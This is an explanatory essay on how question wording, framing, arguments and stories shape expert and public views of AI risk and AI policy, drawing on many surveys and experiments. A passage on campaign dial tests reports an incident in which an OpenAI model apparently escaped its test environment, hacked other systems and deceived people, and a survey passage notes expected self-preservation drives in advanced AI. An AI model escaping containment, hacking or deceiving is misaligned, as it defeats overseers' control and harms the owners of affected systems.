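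Gilardi drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich summary, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), tested the separate question of which risks are better at engaging people.) But Hoes announced the findings on social media by contrasting "current threats" with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the result but objected to the phrase "sci-fi doom". The objection is fair, because "sci-fi" dismisses a risk that the experiments didn't assess.

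### Doomers, accelerationists and safetywashing

"Doomer" usually means someone who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, and opponents use the word more than the people it describes do. It combines a forecast with a policy position, such as support for a pause in AI development. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Someone who shares that estimate expects things to go well, but may still want a pause because a 5% risk of extinction is very large.

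"Accelerationist" describes someone who wants AI to develop faster. Some people use the name for themselves, particularly in the online movement called effective accelerationism, but critics also apply it to anyone who opposes a new rule. Someone who opposes licensing because it might entrench large companies doesn't necessarily want faster development regardless of the consequences. If a reporter writes only that "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree about a bill, readers don't learn what either side wants.

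"Safetywashing" means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly makes AI more capable or improves a company's reputation. Wilfley and colleagues make a related accusation, "ethics washing", against OpenAI. That term fits poorly because, by their own counts, OpenAI almost never mentions ethics, so it can hardly be using the word as cover. "Safetywashing" would fit OpenAI's vocabulary better, but counting words can't prove that charge either. Because the charge is about conduct, a critic would have to compare what the company promised about safety with what it did, such as whether it ran the tests it announced and delayed a model that failed them.

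## Do experts change their answers when the wording changes?

Some changes in wording greatly affect AI researchers' answers, and others make little difference. In one large survey, two descriptions of what sounds like the same event produced forecasts 69 years apart. Researchers' answers should still depend less on wording than those of people who have never thought about "AI safety", who have little to go on except the question itself. Most of the evidence on experts concerns what they expect to happen rather than the policies they support.

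### Every task or every job

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents had all recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and they made up about 15% of the people contacted. The team gave random groups different versions of many questions, partly to find out how much the wording mattered.

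One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached once "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each job better than people and at lower cost. Respondents to both versions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

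| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, so full automation should come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. The researchers put it 69 years later. (When another survey asked the American public about AGI and superintelligence without defining either, the median guesses were only three years apart.)

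Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the two forecasts, which also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It could be a framing effect, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or an economic collapse to hold back research might therefore have given a later date for full automation.

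The question about occupations also had a longer lead-in. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Someone who had just predicted that one job would last another century could hardly then say that machines would be able to do every job in 30 years. The question about tasks did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest case first.

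Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations in the preprint of the paper. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. The first explanation fits poorly with the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, and none of the top five consisted mainly of manual work.

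It's also possible that the two definitions describe different events. A hospital manager, for example, decides which tasks need doing and answers for the result, so a respondent could reasonably doubt that a machine able to do each task separately could do the whole job.

The 69-year gap between the two 50% dates is therefore weak evidence of how much a single word can change experts' forecasts, although critics of expert surveys sometimes cite it for that purpose. Researchers could learn more by giving both definitions the same lead-in. They should also look beyond the 50% date, because the two forecasts were only ten years apart at the 10% mark. The published dates come from averaging every respondent's probabilities, with "never" counted as 100 million years. A minority who think that some jobs will always need people can push the 50% date back by decades without affecting the 10% date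 nearly as much.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The same survey included a cleaner comparison, which kept the same definition and changed only the form of the answer. About half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years can express that equally well in both formats, so this is close to pure equivalence framing.

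The 50% date was 17 years away among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away among people who were given periods and asked for probabilities. Each group had more than 800 members, and earlier surveys in 2016 and 2022 found an effect in the same direction. The numbers in a question may act as hints. People who see a list of periods that runs to 40 years may infer that 40 years is a sensible time to consider, and the other format gives them no such hint.

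Grace and colleagues don't know which question format produces better forecasts, so they gave both equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047, which was 24 years away, therefore averages the two groups' forecasts and matches neither. Comparisons over time are safer because the 2022 survey combined the same two formats. Its combined forecast was 37 years, longer than either format produced in 2023, so researchers really had come to expect faster progress.

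Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Grace and colleagues note that a review published in April 2024 found that AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has kept improving since, so the 2023 dates are now useful mainly as evidence about how people answer questions.

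### Three questions about extinction

Wording had less effect when the survey asked about catastrophe. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
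| Chance that human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the survey, explains that the random assignment was a way to check whether views were robust. By that standard they were fairly robust, since no version moved the median by more than five points. But the answers weren't entirely coherent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second question describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower probability. It got a higher one. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the means is

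$$
1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321}+\frac{26^2}{661}}\approx 2.3
$$

points, compared with a difference of 3.2. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably helped some researchers to imagine the outcome, and people tend to find an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen.

### A 750,000-fold difference

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found a much larger effect. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 forecasters, about half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. It also surveyed members of the public, whose median answer was 5% when they were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

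In a follow-up, the institute asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X" after reading examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median became 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the ratio between the two answers is

$$
\frac{1/20}{1/15{,}000{,}000}=\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{20}=750{,}000
$$

For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold difference.

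The respondents were not AI experts. Williams, who wrote about the survey with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. Staff at the institute expected the format to matter less to the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the 750,000-fold effect were a thousand times smaller among experts, it would still turn a median of 5% into about 1 in 15,000.

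The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also added examples of rare events. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it is the smallest percentage people ordinarily use. The list of rare events shows them how much smaller a number can be, but it may also suggest that a very small number is the right answer. To separate these explanations, the institute could ask one group for odds without examples and another for percentages with the same examples.

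People at the institute and its critics disagree about what to call the effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, cites it as proof that a question's wording can bias answers enormously. One of the panel report's authors replied that it was a problem of measuring low probabilities, and that framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. The distinction is useful because a change of format that turns 5% into 1 in 15 million is unlikely to do anything similar to support for licensing, which people don't express on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude. But calling it a measurement problem doesn't make the 5% reliable, and if respondents had no stable number in mind, both medians are close to being pseudo-opinions.

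### "Slow" progress and a misreported percentage

The forum post was mainly about a newer project, in which the institute regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts about AI. In one question, the panelists considered three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". The critic objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write respectable short stories, and produce songs as good as those from a major record label. Household robots could load a dishwasher with some human help. No scenario described AI that had hardly improved since 2025.

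The critic worried about anchoring, in which the options offered pull people's answers towards them. If the lowest option already includes a lot of progress, panelists may come to see that much progress as the minimum. The report's author replied that panelists only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Those people and the critic were reading the same description, so they disagreed partly about what AI could do in 2025.

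The panel saw only one version of the scenarios, so neither side could settle whether the wording biased the answers. The label "slow" may have misled readers of the results more than it influenced the panelists. Panelists read several paragraphs describing what "slow" meant, but someone who reads only that experts expect "slow progress" could easily imagine much less progress than those paragraphs described.

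The institute also reported the results incorrectly. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A predicted share of the vote can be very different from a probability. For example, a candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote and has a secure ten-point lead has much more than a 55% chance of winning.

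The difference matters because two panelists could both answer 23% while expecting very different outcomes. One might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does, which also averages to 23%. Only the second panelist sees any chance that most experts will call progress rapid.

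The institute asked in this way because no objective test can determine which scenario has come true, whereas it can score and reward forecasters against a future vote. The report's author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities and offered only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" one. According to the post, the institute corrected its report on 2 December 2025 to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The author had also said that the institute was testing the effects of framing within the panel and would share more later.

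### Do experts know the words?

Experts could also disagree because they don't share a vocabulary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew various terms, including some from ordinary machine learning for comparison. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

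| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
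| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Markov random fields | A type of statistical model | 41% |

The paper's abstract overstates this by giving 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. The last row also helps in interpreting the others, since it shows that many AI experts are unfamiliar with specialist terms from their own field.

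People can agree with an idea without knowing its label. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Asking respondents whether they believed in "instrumental convergence" would have missed many who agreed with the idea.

Field found that people who knew AI safety terms worried more, and suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 respondents knew the term, so the 15% is four people. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on the subject. They would naturally know the terms and share the concern, and they strongly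 disagreed that people can always turn AI off. Worry could also lead people to read about safety and so learn the terms. Reading a short text about AI didn't significantly change respondents' views, though only about 22 people read each text.

Some respondents to this survey may have agreed with statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. Of the respondents, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern. But a newspaper could cite only the first figure to report that experts were alarmed, or only the second to report that they were sceptical.

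### Experts and officials on policy

None of these surveys randomly assigned experts to see the same AI policy under different names. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research". They defined it as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI and gave half the respondents four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. The other half also saw a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models.

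People dispute whether "safety" includes bias, and the British government removed bias from its institute's remit. Adding it to the survey's list of AI safety examples made no detectable difference to researchers' answers. The survey had 1,329 respondents, so an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations is unlikely. Overall, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Perhaps researchers had their own idea of AI safety and paid little attention to the list, or one more example among five was too small a change. The result doesn't show how they would have responded to a different name, such as "AI ethics research".

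The survey also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Americans look much more cautious in recent polls, in which nearly two-thirds say AI is advancing too fast. But the researchers answered years earlier, and they had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes a common argument against slowing down, that rivals would carry on. Asking the public and experts the same question at the same time would allow a fairer comparison.

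Elected officials have more influence over policy than most researchers, but they may know less about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The questions were the same in both years, so wording can't explain the increase. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

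Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, and 72% favoured regulation that "ensures" AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 52% favoured auditing AI hiring systems for bias, one practical way to make them fairer. Like "halting the rising crime rate" in the American spending surveys, the more popular of the last two options promised a result. But it also covered far more than hiring, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap came from that promise.

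Of the officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and up to 26% answered "don't know" to questions about its effects. They could therefore be nearly as sensitive to labels as their voters. Researchers could test this by asking half of a similar sample about "licensing" AI developers and the other half about "safety approval", keeping the policy's terms the same. With about 250 officials in each half, however, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 9 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

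## Do arguments and stories move opinion more than single words?

Voters and officials usually encounter a term like "licensing" in a speech, news story or campaign message that gives them reasons to want the policy or to fear it. Researchers have tested such messages about AI, from single sentences to articles of more than 400 words. The longer messages changed people's beliefs about AI considerably, but changed their support for policies much less. The one large experiment with a follow-up found no detectable effect about two months later.

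None of these experiments varied both a label and an argument among the same people, so the comparison with single words is indirect. No message about AI changed support for a policy by anything close to the 44-point gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". But that pair is an extreme case, and some label changes have no effect.

### From one sentence to a whole article

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One randomly assigned group read a "social progress" message, that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read a "Pandora's box" message, that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither. Participants then rated their support for developing AI,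 funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 (hostile) to 4 (supportive).

Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 with no message. Only the gap between the two messages was statistically significant, and it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Pictures made no clear difference by themselves but did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Siri and Alexa to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with killer machines from films.

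In May 2024, another American experiment used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article said AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. People who read the negative article rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care and other areas 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read neither. The positive article raised the ratings by 0.40 points. The negative article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no significant effect on it.

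The longer text probably explains much of the difference from the 2020 results, but AI had also become far more familiar by 2024. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. This left 829 and 877 people in the article groups, compared with 1,330 in the control group. Unless the researchers planned unequal groups, the rule removed many impatient readers, and the effects describe people who pay more attention than most.

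### Beliefs change more than policies

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message, a text about how AI saves energy, or a text about how much energy it consumes. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table converts the results of all three experiments to percentages of each scale's full range to make them roughly comparable.

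| Experiment and outcome | Change after a positive message | Change after a negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues: support for AI | +2.3 (not significant) | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Mock news articles: belief that AI's effects will be good | +6.7 | −13.3 |
| Mock news articles: importance of federal regulation | Not significant | +3.5 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: belief that AI will help the environment | +10.3 | −14.7 |
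| Brodeur and colleagues: support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.7 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +7.7 | −3.1 |

In both later experiments, negative messages changed beliefs about four to five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The effect on support for environmental rules may be zero. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, the result would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Their abstract also reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, although that effect missed the threshold even on a one-sided test.

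Someone can come to think worse of AI without concluding that a regulator would improve it, and someone who expects great benefits may still want rules. The subsidy result suggests that a message affects support for a policy when it is about what the policy would do. The positive text was mainly about energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidy would pay for, while the negative text was about AI in general.

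Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. The label "AI" may have mattered more. People who read about energy-saving buildings also became more willing to pay for a chatbot, which has little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group the two technologies together because both are called AI.

### Three speeches and a petition

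The largest experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), also measured whether people would act. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, again with a preregistered design. Randomly assigned groups read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

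Participants then said whether politicians should "intervene" on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions matching the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (points) | Willing to sign any petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
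| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Changes in attitudes therefore did not match changes in willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but the size of the drop differed between petitions. Nearly all of the drop after the balanced statement came from the optimistic petition, which lost 3.4 points, while most of the drop after the optimistic statement came from the pessimistic petition, which lost 2.3. The statements seem to have discouraged people who would have signed a petition for one side without persuading many to sign for the other. This fits the finding that each one-sided statement had most of its effect on people who initially disagreed with it.

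Willingness to sign is also a poor measure of action. About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did so on the website. Those signers, around 340 people across four groups and three countries, were too few to show whether the statements affected real signatures.

The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention, yet all three statements slightly increased support for specific policies, including minimum wages, training and stronger regulation. The word "intervene" may explain this difference, since people may associate it with politicians meddling and not think of a training programme as intervention.

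### Stories

A story about one person might persuade people when a general argument does not. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested this with an AI think tank that emailed all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave facts from experts, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

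In one experiment, legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click on a link or sign up for a webinar. Facts worked equally well, and stories about ethics did as well as stories about economic competition. But the experiment measured only attention. A legislator might click on a story to prepare a reply to it, and nobody recorded how the recipients later voted.

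More recent work, on subjects other than AI policy, suggests that a story can make a problem feel closer without changing policy attitudes to the same degree. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future policy or disaster, with a language model suggesting the next words. The study compared these stories with expert-written ones on the same topics. Writing about a delayed medical appointment or a cyberattack on satellites made each problem feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but attitudes shifted by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, compared with 0.54 on satellite security.

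Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that science funding is the more polarising subject. In the science experiment, people who already knew something about the issue hardly changed their attitudes. If the same is true of AI policy, personal stories will become less persuasive as voters grow familiar with it.

### What campaigners have tested

People who want to influence AI policy also run tests, often with focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women heard scripts about AI risk and turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment.

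In July, the script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups.

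Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. The measures included government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". This resembles the pattern with "intervention", and it is the closest these tests came to comparing labels. But a list of measures tells people much more than "more regulation" does, so conservatives may have been reacting to the content rather than the wording. In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support for the rules without winning the argument about catastrophe.

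Focus groups like these can't show how large an effect is. Nobody assigned people at random to hear the incident or the warnings, and the August script also replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing", and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants also hear one another's reactions, so their answers aren't independent. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Even a randomised comparison of two groups of 40 would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The groups are more useful as a source of ideas, such as the suggestion that conservatives want evidence rather than authority.

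The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, based *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) on 100 short interviews, discussion groups with 36 people and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The experiments tested messages about bias in AI, including the claim that AI "amplifies" society's prejudices. They took place between July 2022 and March 2023, when most people had little or no experience of chatbots.

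Before the survey experiments, the institute tested five definitions of AI on 250 people. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one randomly assigned definition and rated the statements again. Two definitions worked best. One described AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and the other described it as something that finds such patterns without having "awareness or consciousness like humans do". About a fifth of participants said their understanding had changed.

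FrameWorks Institute concluded that simply reading a definition improves understanding. But every participant read one, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants could also score higher by repeating what they had just read, since one of the test's nine statements was that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data". A definition useful for discussing bias also isn't neutral for every purpose. Someone who has just learned that AI finds patterns may see less reason to regulate AI agents that act on their own.

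Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Some of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

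This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changes people's minds. A message could come last and still persuade people, and Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could sharply lower its score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist. The ranking is still compatible with the focus groups, since the Hugging Face incident was a real example of a danger that had been abstract.

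### The race with China

In almost every debate about slowing or regulating AI, someone argues that the United States is in a race with China and must not lose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on how well this argument works with politicians: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The evidence suggests a less dramatic effect on the public.

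Zhang and Dafoe tested the argument in the 2019 American survey that also compared "AI" with "robots". They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short news articles or none, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then judged two policies, investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China, each described with its main drawback.

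Of the three articles, only the one quoting Musk had a detectable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. The article in favour of racing had none. The Musk result is fragile because the Hawking article also warned of war but had no detectable effect, and because testing three articles on two policies gave six chances to find an effect. If none of the articles worked and the six tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", because everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning.

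Newer surveys show that many Americans care about the AI race but don't treat it as a reason to avoid rules. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Only 12% thought it was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure. A warning about "losing the lead" will therefore puzzle many people who think China is already ahead.

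Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters in April chose stricter rules even if they meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The firm's March 2025 survey had a similar result, as did a poll described in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026), though that poll's sponsor, a coalition of artists' groups, wants limits on AI. These polls show that the argument about falling behind China fails to persuade most voters when the question states the trade-off openly. We can't tell from them how many voters the argument does persuade, because the pollsters didn't ask a random group about stricter rules without mentioning China.

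Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested the language of the AI race by showing almost 6,200 Americans quotations without the speakers' names. A call by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, to "help our companies win" and remove red tape drew 35% agreement and 21% disagreement, while Pope Leo XIV's appeal to developers to "cultivate moral discernment" drew 60% agreement. The quotations differed in much more than their view of competition, and few people would object to moral discernment. Toscano and Stone's institute has also campaigned against blocking state AI laws.

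People can want their country to lead in AI and still want oversight of the technology. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust with advanced AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among the arrangements listed, multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular, ahead of the US government. Sargent and colleagues present this as a choice of who should oversee the systems, but the question was about who should "manage and operate" them. Someone might trust a partnership to run an AI system and want the government to regulate it.

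In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, participants in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Participants in the United States and China, the two countries supposedly in an AI race, did not, though only the Chinese participants clearly preferred national regulation.

### Rival messages and fading effects

Most of these experiments gave people only one side of an argument, whereas opponents reply in a real campaign. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, small ones in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and negligible ones on behaviour.

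Few AI studies have tested competing messages. People who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences had an average score of 2.55, between the scores for each sentence alone. The effects of each sentence alone were so small that the experiment could hardly have detected whether the two messages cancelled out. YouGov's 2023 poll on a six-month pause had the same problem. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,035 Americans that included competing interpretations, but the messages were tweets about AI image generators, not policy.

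The most informative case is Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which gave arguments for both sides and still raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. That is almost exactly the sum of the optimistic effect (−2.6) and the pessimistic one (+6.7), though the match is partly luck, since each estimate has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The politician in the balanced statement also promised to act on both fronts, which could itself make intervention sound normal. Still, the result suggests that when people hear opposing arguments together, the stronger one may keep some of its effect.

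The same experiment is the only one of these AI studies that checked whether the effects lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for comparing two of them was

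$$
1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.64\times0.36}{748}}\approx 0.049
$$

or 4.9 points. The follow-up would therefore probably have detected the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if all of it had survived, but it could easily have missed half of it. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government also came between the two surveys, and could have drowned out a few paragraphs by an invented politician.

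Other kinds of messages might affect opinion for longer. Battiston and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effects of new information last longer than those of a change in emphasis, and GovAI recommended testing newspaper opinion pieces, which had long-lasting effects in an earlier study. Someone who learns that an AI model hacked other computers may remember it after forgetting who told them. Nobody has yet questioned a random group about such an incident months later, or measured the effect of hearing the same argument about AI every week for a year.

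## What does careful communication about AI policy require?

Nobody knows how long a message about AI affects people's opinions, but researchers have learned enough about wording to prevent some common mistakes. Much of the responsibility for preventing them falls on people who write survey questions, because reporters can't recover information that the survey didn't collect.

### Writing the question

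A question about a policy should specify what the policy would require or forbid, who would have to obey, which AI systems it would cover and when it would end. Otherwise respondents have to guess, as they do with "moratorium" and "guardrails". Lundgren and Tallberg measured general attitudes before their main experiment by asking participants how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The question suits that purpose, but the answers would be poor evidence of support for any particular law.

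Respondents also need a realistic alternative to weigh a policy against. Most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose a ban over no regulation, but most chose guardrails over a ban. A pollster with room for only one comparison should compare the proposed policy with whatever policy is most likely if the proposal fails.

Survey respondents without an opinion need a way to say so. Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote a guide to AI opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that only 11% of the survey questions in their database offered a "don't know" option. They also mention a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician who didn't exist. When the AI Policy Institute gave Californians a "not sure" option on whether Governor Newsom should sign SB 1047, about a third chose it.

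A good question also includes a downside that respondents might experience themselves. In Fathom's survey, support for verifying AI stayed high when the question mentioned slower innovation, but support for international cooperation fell by 13 points when the question mentioned that the United States would give up some control. The question should include a downside for the rival option too, so that the wording doesn't favor it.

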